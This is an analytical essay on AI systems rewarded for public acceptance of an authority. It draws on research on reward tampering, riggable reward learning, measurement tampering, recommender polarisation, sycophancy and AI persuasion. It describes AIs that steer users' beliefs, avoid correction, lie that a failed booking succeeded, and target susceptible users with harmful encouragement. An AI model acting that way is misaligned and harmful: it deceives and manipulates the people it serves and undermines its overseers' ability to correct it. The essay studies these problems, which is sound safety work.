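If no path runs through a variable, the AI has no incentive to influence it, but a path shows only that such an incentive is possible. After the city removes the campaign, the AI may still write letters, and letters can in principle influence standards. The path through standards therefore stays in the graph, although the calculation shows that the AI has no incentive to influence them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet established how often agents have the incentives that their graphs allow.

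A graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. The AI that divided its effort between repair and messaging had far more to gain from effective messages than from weak ones, but the graph is the same in both cases.

This analysis depends on drawing the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues consider this partly manageable because many causal relationships follow directly from how designers build the agent and its objective. The arrow from acceptance to the score is one example, since the city chose it. But whether letters change residents' standards depends on the residents, so the city would have to do research to find out. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a procedure for drawing the arrows that lead to utility nodes, but it starts from a graph of how the other variables influence each other, which the city does not know.

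A diagram that omits an arrow can hide an incentive. If the AI also chooses who receives the survey, a path leads from its decision to the score without passing through acceptance. Repairs might also raise residents' expectations. If repairs would have brought acceptance to 0.64 under unchanged standards, but acceptance reaches only 0.60 because residents come to demand more, the AI would gain from keeping expectations low. It then has an incentive to influence standards even without a campaign.

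Two people can draw different graphs of the same machine. Carey describes an agent that learns to estimate each action's reward and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the reward as the agent's utility, the agent can have an incentive to control the future state of its environment. If the modeller instead treats the estimate as the utility, influence on that state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the machine behaves identically. A city that trained its AI this way could choose the second graph and conclude that the AI has no incentive to control standards.

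Side effects do not count as incentives, however harmful they are. Everitt and colleagues remove the recommender's incentive by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases its reward. But as *Counterfactual control incentives* points out, the arrow from the posts to the later opinions remains, so the recommender may still change them.

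Carey therefore defines an impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a set distance from where some baseline policy would have left it. Such an incentive is possible whenever the decision influences both the variable and the utility, even if the variable has no effect on the utility. A designer could penalise the agent for this impact, but the penalty creates an instrumental control incentive, because the agent gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. If the city penalised its AI for any change in standards, the AI would have a reason to work against newspapers and campaigners trying to change them.

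The graphical criterion applies to one agent making one decision. It can cover an AI that writes letters every quarter if the modeller treats the AI's whole policy as a single decision, but the analysis then cannot show which letter an incentive applies to. This matters because an incentive can depend on the agent's other choices. In Carey's example, a lock opens with the combination 9, 9. An agent that has entered 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but one that has entered 8 does not, because no second digit will open the lock.

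People also adapt to the AI. Residents may discount its messages, and the council may reword the survey. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the diagrams to causal games, in which several agents have their own decisions and utilities. Extra nodes represent the rule by which each agent decides, so the graph can show when one agent's rule depends on another's.

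Carey expects this kind of analysis to rule out some incentives that a single-agent graph allows, because rational opponents will not behave arbitrarily. But it could also reveal incentives that the single-agent graph rules out. For example, an AI that never wrote to residents might still influence their standards if a newspaper changed its reporting in response to how the AI decided claims.

### Incentive and intention

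An AI can have an incentive that does not affect its choice. Suppose the campaign earned only 0.55, repairing errors earned 0.60, and repairs combined with the campaign's effect on standards would earn 0.65. If the AI cannot do both, it repairs errors and leaves standards alone. By the definition, it still has an incentive on standards, because its score would be different if residents had the standards the campaign would have produced.

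Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by an agent's reasons for choosing an action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been sure to bring about the outcome. Someone who waters plants intends them to grow, because they would have no reason to water plants that were sure to grow anyway. Likewise, an AI that runs the campaign for 0.70 intends to lower standards, because doing nothing would also score 0.70 if standards were going to fall anyway. The AI that chooses repair over the weaker campaign has no such intention. But Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so the graph alone cannot distinguish the two AIs.

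Experiments might show whether an incentive changes what a running agent does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which concerns personal AI assistants, calls the analysis of causal diagrams descriptive and proposes to measure this effect. Ward and colleagues test whether an agent intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and checking whether the agent then behaves differently. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, the model's first answer was intended to get the user an ambulance.

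The city could run a similar test in a trial by telling the AI that residents have already stopped requiring human review and seeing whether it drops its messages about human review. But the result would need careful interpretation. GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to know them already. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. The city's AI might likewise drop its messages only because it expected residents to stop asking about human review.

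## Comparison with reward tampering and influence on user preferences

An AI that raises its score by changing what residents believe resembles two behaviours that researchers have studied in other settings. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In preference influence, a system such as a video recommender changes its users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Each comparison explains part of the city's problem, but a score based on acceptance violates assumptions behind these analyses.

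### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A reward function, usually a computer program, computes the observed reward from information about the world. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three ways to tamper with this process. The agent can rewrite the program, influence the people whose feedback trains it, or manipulate the information it receives.

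Everitt and colleagues illustrate all three with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square and pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want it to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. At each step the agent receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b can each be 1 or −1. The designers intend a = 1 and b = −1, but the game starts with the two values the wrong way round, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares each flip one of the values when the agent steps on them.

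An agent that maximises its observed reward stays away from the user, changes a to 1, and collects both rocks and diamonds. It tampers in two ways, by avoiding the feedback that would have corrected the reward function and by changing the function itself.

In another version of the game, the reward function is correct, but its input covers only four squares near the agent. The agent can make these squares appear to contain diamonds, in effect by taping pictures to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, because the function still works as designed but on false information.

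An agent can also exploit a badly designed reward function without tampering with it. If the function gives a high reward to a situation the designers did not want, the agent only has to bring that situation about.

### The same acts in the city

All three forms of tampering have counterparts in the city.

| Form of tampering | In the gridworld | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the reward function | Flipping the value of diamonds | Changing the scoring program so that it counts "don't know" as yes |
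| Corrupting the feedback | Avoiding the user who would correct the values | Steering the residents whose ratings train the scoring program |
| Corrupting the inputs | Taping fake diamonds to the lens | Filling in surveys for residents who did not reply |

The city can prevent much of the first and third by keeping the scoring program and the survey forms out of the AI's reach. It must still decide what counts as a corrupted input. Everitt and colleagues allow for some normal variation, since an agent that shares a camera with its reward function changes the input whenever it turns its head. Tampering begins when the relationship between the world and the input leaves the range the designers intended. Response rates in the city will vary from quarter to quarter, but an AI is clearly outside that range if it sends the survey link only to people whose claims it has granted, or if its letters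 hint that a resident's benefit depends on the answer.

Steering residents' beliefs is harder to classify. The invented city counts the people who say yes. The counting rule never changes, and the residents are part of the world it measures, so persuading them is more like pushing a diamond into the goal area than like flipping its value. If the city instead trained a program on residents' ratings of the AI's letters and used that program to score the AI, letters that flattered the raters would corrupt the feedback.

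Everitt and colleagues accept that what counts as reward tampering depends on how someone models the situation. Flipping a and b is tampering only because the designers regard those two values as the reward function, rather than as an ordinary part of the board, and have said how the agent should behave around them.

Whether a problem is called reward tampering matters because different problems need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes an agent that manipulates the measurement from one that exploits a reward function that works as built but captures the designers' aim poorly. The first problem calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal, and the second calls for a better reward function. If the AI persuades residents and the city's survey counts their answers accurately, the problem is of the second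 kind, so making the survey completely secure would not weaken the AI's incentive to persuade.

### Users whose preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the person as something the agent can change. It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to the Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward. θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

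The designer must now choose which version of the person does the evaluating. One option is to let the person judge each step as they are at that moment, which gives the objective

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where s is the state of the world, a is the action and t is the time step. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this, because each click comes from the user's current self. So does the city, since each survey asks residents what they believe that quarter.

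In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. The converted Bob rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. An AI that adds up reward over more than two steps therefore does best to convert Bob at once and keep him converted, although the original Bob would not want this even for a future in which he was a believer.

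The legitimacy score makes influence even easier. After converting Bob, the AI has to keep showing him conspiracy theories to earn its reward, whereas a resident who has stopped requiring human review can keep saying yes without further messages.

Carroll and colleagues dispute the defense that converting Bob is best if the numbers are right, because adding the numbers up assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale. If the original Bob knew how the AI would use his ratings, he could lower the first one until conversion was no longer the best option. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and so on without end. The city's survey prevents this escalation by giving each resident one answer per quarter. But a resident who would be horrified to learn of the manipulation can then register only a single no, whereas Bob's first rating at least reduced the AI's reward by 100 points.

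The numbers alone also aren't enough to tell whether influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues apply the same mathematics to Diana, who is tired and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she starts. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. In the city, one campaign might persuade residents to give up a safeguard they need, and another might persuade them to accept a fair rule they had disliked. If both campaigns had the same effect on acceptance, they would earn the same reward.

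### Long horizons and lasting influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its reward. It covers a finite world in which every action has a certain result and the person has two possible reward functions. In some situation the AI can reach, an action is available that permanently switches the person from the first function to the second. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could by any policy that avoids it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. Any reward the AI gives up to make the switch is a one-time loss, while the advantage keeps accumulating.

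In the earlier city example, repairing errors brought acceptance to 0.60 and a campaign to lower standards brought it to 0.70. Suppose residents resent the campaign at first, so acceptance drops to 0.20 for one quarter, but their standards then stay low permanently. Over H quarters, the campaign yields a total reward of 0.20 + 0.70(H − 1), and repair yields 0.60H. The totals are equal over five quarters, and the campaign yields more over six or more.

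Public opinion is rarely so permanent. The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob either, because he recovers as soon as the AI stops influencing him. Influence is rewarded in his case because the AI never has to stop, and an AI that writes to residents every quarter would not have to stop either. A long horizon favours repairs over letters that residents quickly forget, but it equally favours any lasting change in their standards.

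Shortening the horizon would remove some of these incentives and create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement today but teaches users to distrust the recommendations. A recommender that counts only the next click has an incentive to use it, which looking further ahead should remove. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover how to make users addicted, which takes time. The city faces the same trade-off between an AI that slants this quarter's letters and one that gradually changes what residents expect of their government.

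### An AI that obeys whichever authority people accept

Acceptance can also matter to an AI that gets no reward for it. If the AI must follow either the council or the national ministry, whichever more residents accept, then acceptance determines the AI's task. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the general case of agents that are still learning their reward function while acting to maximise it.

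Their main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer settles the question. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because the choice of parent already determined it.

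Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour affects which reward function it can expect to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents were certain to agree, because asking either one would reveal what both thought.

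Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother reduces the reward by one point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the mother is the worse action under both reward functions.

The city's AI could reason in the same way. Suppose the council's rules are simple, so the AI would score 10 under the council and 1 under the ministry. It expects a 30% chance that residents will prefer the council, so its expected score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. A campaign for the council would raise this chance to 80%, but it would take time and lower the AI's score by 2 points under either body's rules. With the campaign, the expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 − 2 = 6.2. The AI therefore expects to score higher if it campaigns, even though both the council and the ministry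 would judge that it had done its job less well.

The city's AI might also try to prevent residents from deciding. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, an agent could ask a parent which career to pursue, or go straight to some money or a stethoscope. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its objective was an even mixture of two reward functions, so it learned to avoid asking and take the money. This earned it 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one. If the city's AI had to follow a mixture of both bodies' rules until the next survey, and expected the survey to favour the ministry, it would have a similar reason to get the survey postponed.

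A designer might therefore require that the AI leave each authority's chance of winning unchanged, but Armstrong and colleagues show that this is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is then rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the other side's reward function, which rewards a win by its opponent. Each function still has a 50% chance, so the process is not riggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

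Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the city, which presumably chose to follow public acceptance so that the AI would respond when residents changed their minds. Proposals to use earlier or hypothetical beliefs instead are meant to keep the public's authority while removing the AI's influence over it.

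### When belief itself is the target

*Defining AI wireheading* defines wireheading as taking control of a measuring system instead of optimising the property that the system estimates. By this definition, holding a lighter to a thermometer to raise its reading is wireheading, but turning on the heating is not, because it raises the temperature that the thermometer is meant to measure. The paper adds that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", because the measurement may be all that anyone wanted.

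If the city's aim is acceptance, an AI that changes residents' beliefs to make them more accepting serves that aim, and the survey correctly records the increase. This is tampering only if there is some other aim that the AI has failed to serve.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a test from short programs in which a thief may or may not take a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check whether the vault's contents have a diamond's shine, hardness and name. In some programs, the thief takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of the same hardness remains and altered code reports the right shine and name. A detector has to distinguish these cases from those in which the diamond is still there.

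The city could likewise check its survey against the number of appeals and the rate at which residents follow the rules. After a successful campaign, all three might indicate high acceptance. If the city wants acceptance, all three measurements are correct, and a detector has no error to find. They are false only if the city meant them to measure something else, such as whether it treats applicants well.

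On that second view, residents act as the city's sensors. Telling them falsely that an official reviews every refusal is like tampering with a sensor, because it changes what they report without changing how refusals are handled. Lowering their standards is harder to judge, since a fair argument can do that too. Calling a change tampering requires deciding which changes fall within the intended range, and this is a moral question as well as a technical one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice.

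The city can't avoid the question by asking what residents would believe if nobody influenced them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. The way the city asks residents may therefore shape the acceptance it measures.

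Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence by comparison with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This definition is at least definite, but it also counts the AI as influencing residents when it wins their acceptance by repairing errors.

### Acceptance changes the world

In the gridworld, the values a and b affect only the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world. For agents that learn from users, they make the same assumption about the data users provide. Their remedies for reward function tampering depend on this assumption. Without it, an agent can have a reason to change its reward function other than making reward easier to get. For example, if others can see the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

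People act on whether they accept an authority, so public acceptance is not private in this sense. Abiri argues that voluntary compliance, cooperation and durable policy depend on whether the public recognises an authority, and notes that public doubts about social media platforms put them at risk of losing users and facing intervention by regulators.

This means that removing acceptance from the score may not remove the incentive to change it. Suppose the city instead rewards its AI for the share of claims it decides correctly. To decide a claim correctly, the AI needs the claimant to report any change in income. In this example, 90% of claimants who accept the city's right to decide do so, against 60% of the others. If half of claimants accept the city, 75% report their changes. If the AI raises acceptance to 70%, 81% do. The campaign that lowers standards now adds 6 percentage points to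 a score that does not mention acceptance. The path in the causal diagram has become longer:

decision → messaging → standards → acceptance → compliance → correct decisions → score

Everitt and colleagues recognise that their assumptions will often hold only partly, and recommend judging each case separately. The privacy assumption is especially implausible here, since one of the main reasons to value acceptance is that it affects behaviour. The AI that chooses whom to obey has a further reason to steer acceptance, because residents who come to prefer the council may also cooperate with it more, which would make the council's rules even easier for the AI to carry out.

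### Many residents and a willing authority

Bob is the only person in his example, so the AI's influence on him affects nobody else. In the city, persuading some residents can harm others. Of the 100 residents in the first example, 30 withheld acceptance because they required human review and did not believe that it existed. If the AI persuades 20 of them to drop this requirement, acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, and the council has much less reason to appoint an official. The other ten must then also do without human review, although they still require it.

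Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to a society by treating its aggregated preferences as the changing reward function. That would represent the city's score well, but the aggregate would not show which residents' preferences had changed or who was worse off as a result.

Influence can also reach people who have no contact with the AI. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, people's values change slightly at random and also move towards their neighbours' average, their assistant's picture of their past values, and the values that suit current conditions. The shift towards neighbours equals a constant times the gap between their average and the person's own values. If the constant is 0.2 and half of a resident's neighbours have lowered their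 standards by one unit, this shift lowers the resident's own standards by 0.1 in one step, even if the resident has never read one of the AI's letters.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances, so the two can keep agreeing even as their shared values become outdated. The city's AI differs because it pulls everyone towards the same answer instead of pulling each person towards their own past values. But acceptance could also stay high while the benefits system got worse, because the AI's score depends on residents' agreement and not on their circumstances.

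The council might not mind if the AI's letters were slanted, because it benefits directly from acceptance, which makes its decisions easier to enforce and its members easier to re-elect. Officials who noticed the slant would have a reason not to correct it. The analysis of reward tampering instead assumes a user who wants diamonds, gets little or nothing directly from the values of a and b, and would correct them if they were wrong.

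They could also defend the letters in respectable terms. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions deliberately shape preferences and consider it part of their job, as when schools teach tolerance or health services discourage smoking. A council could describe a campaign to lower residents' standards as civic education.

Real reforms can serve the same purpose. Abiri describes how platforms responded to doubts about their authority by writing rules in quasi-legal language and offering appeals. Meta, the owner of Facebook, created the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Abiri thinks such measures can justify how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so. If the city's AI proposed a similar board, the council could welcome it both as a better procedure and as a way to raise acceptance, and residents would struggle to tell which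 aim had motivated the proposal. The user whom the agent cheats in the gridworld can also correct its reward function, whereas the residents whom the city's AI misleads cannot change its score, because only the council can.

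## Evidence from systems trained on approval and from persuasion experiments

No published experiment appears to have trained an AI on the perceived legitimacy of an authority. Research on AI and legitimacy, such as Abiri's work and *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), mostly concerns when automated decisions are legitimate, not how an AI behaves when rewarded for acceptance. The evidence about the city's AI is therefore indirect.

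In some experiments, researchers train a system on a kind of approval other than perceived legitimacy, such as clicks, ratings or simulated votes, and check whether it learns to influence the people who give it. These experiments are mainly relevant to the premise that an AI can learn to raise its score by shaping beliefs. In other experiments, researchers instruct an AI to persuade people and measure how far their opinions move. These are relevant to the premise that people's acceptance of an AI can rise without a change in its conduct.

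### Simulated recommenders

The early experiments used simple recommenders and simulated users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that predict what people will click. Like the city's forecasting AI, these systems can become more accurate by making people easier to predict.

In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, which involves no users, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less in the next round. Programs that learned only from each round's error almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained a population of programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These programs often made a bad prediction in one round to get an easier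 one in the next, although the measure of success had not changed.

The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and readers who disliked the top articles came back less often. Over 20 trials, recommenders that had gone through the selection process became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment does not measure how much real readers change. It shows that the training method can determine whether a system exploits influence it already has.

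A city might therefore reward its AI only for the current quarter's survey and still get an AI that plans ahead. If the city ran several versions and kept the one that scored best at the end of the year, it could select a version that had lowered residents' standards in the spring. Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between environments so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

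Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that can influence what its users click on. It shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. One of the five simulated users, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

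The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the posts identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, and in the second half it showed posts from the user's own side. Showing the left-wing user a right-wing post lost an average of 0.3 clicks, so seven such posts lost 2.1. The recommender recovers this loss if the user's chance of clicking rises from 40% to 54% over the last 15 posts, and the simulation let it rise as high as 75%. The centrist user could not be polarised, and the recommender showed that user centrist posts.

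A crude rule did about as well without this strategy by choosing sources at random for the first third of the posts and then staying with whichever had earned the most clicks. Polarising users was hardly necessary, yet the system learned to do it in repeated training runs. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a learning method that provably approaches the best available policy, so even a slight advantage for manipulation would be enough for the system to learn it. The training of large language models has no such guarantee, so a small advantage might not lead them to manipulate.

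### Language models trained on ratings and votes

A language model can influence people in many more ways than a recommender with three sources. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and adjusted the model towards the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones. The 128,000 opening situations included users seeking emotional support, a booking, advice about a risky action, or an answer to a political question.

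The model had already gone through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all of these situations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to act on harmful urges and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that users could not see and did not like to hear about, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The city's AI would do much the same if it falsely announced that an official reviews every refusal, since residents cannot easily check this either.

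An AI can learn to manipulate people even when few of them are susceptible. In one version of the emotional-support task, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. If 2% of the city's residents were similarly susceptible, an auditor who read 100 of the city's letters at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none sent to them. But manipulating 2% of residents can raise acceptance by at most 2 percentage points, so the city's AI would gain little unless far more residents were susceptible.

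Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. They then had another model remove harmful-looking conversations before each round. The booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all. In terms of the city example, it stopped giving people false information and started to lower their standards. A city that screened its AI's letters only for false claims might get the same result.

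Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and deliberately included ones who reward bad behaviour. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to identify such users, but not how common they are. Flattery is also less useful to an AI rewarded for a legitimacy score than to one rewarded for a thumbs-up. An AI can earn a thumbs-up from a user who likes agreement without changing that user's views. But a resident who rejects the city's right to decide will still reject it if the AI merely agrees with them.

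On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

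Users' approval also made the problem harder to catch. Some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trial comparisons rated it well, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company launched it because of these ratings. A city that trained its AI on a survey could not rely on the same survey to check for manipulation. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but this could also reward slower forms of influence. OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought each may have contributed, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

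Voting for someone is closer to accepting their authority than giving a thumbs-up is. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. For each of 1,024 candidates, 20 simulated voters chose between two statements, and the model then trained on the one the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the voters' reasons.

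With this second version, the Llama model won about 55% of contests against the untrained model on candidates it had not seen before. The share of its statements containing disinformation, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, or roughly one more statement in every 75. The share with populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%. The abstract makes the effect sound more dramatic by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models. The gain in votes is Llama's, while the rise in disinformation is Qwen's and is a relative increase, from 5.7% to 7.0% of statements. Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes from the training that produced that rise.

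Training also did not always make the models less truthful. When El and Zou trained Llama to write popular social media posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Their voters were also simulated, and they checked only their sales pitch results with real people, who preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

These experiments support the premise that AI models can learn through training to gain approval by influencing people, even models far weaker than today's best. They provide less evidence about whether an AI would choose influence over good conduct. El and Zou's models could not improve a candidate's record, and the booking assistant could not repair its tool, whereas the city's AI can repair errors. The recommender with five simulated users did have an honest strategy that worked about as well, and training did not lead it to use that strategy, but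 this is thin evidence for predicting how an AI in a benefits office would behave.

### How far AI moves opinions

Persuasion experiments use real people, whereas the training experiments mostly simulated the people who gave approval. The most demanding persuasion experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against skilled human persuaders and collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political part, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

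| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. This supports the premise that messages can raise approval without any change in conduct, because the policies stayed the same.

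The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggests why persuasion could take an AI little effort. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 for the restricted one, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across humans and AI. An AI that writes thousands of letters can supply claims with almost no extra effort, whereas repairing each decision takes some work.

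Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested falsehood more directly by having 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered belief when it argued against it. People who heard the case for the theory also reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it, so a model can mislead people and be trusted more as a result.

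Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. The same instruction would probably weaken a false announcement by the city more than a campaign to lower standards, which needs no falsehoods. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the conspiracies, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could also tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that scored its own AI on users' acceptance of the company's rules could tilt debate about those rules in this way.

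Most of the effect had worn off when 2,782 of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study rated their policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The city's AI would therefore have a reason to send its most persuasive letters shortly before each quarterly survey.

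### Who listens to the message

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

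Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The covert effect may have been small because the topic rarely came up, because arguments slipped into other conversations are weak, or both. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

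Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, likewise consider both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. If 5% of the city's residents had a conversation that raised acceptance among them by 21 points, acceptance across the whole city would rise by about 1 point. To get the gains in the earlier example of effective messages, the AI would need a much larger audience, or messages that people pass on.

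Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that AI persuasion has not shown up outside experiments. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so if the models were as persuasive in practice as in the laboratory, we should see the results. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from a paid 14-minute chat, but it applies less well to a benefits office, which doesn't have to compete for attention as a campaign does. Applicants open the city's letters because they need to know whether they will be paid.

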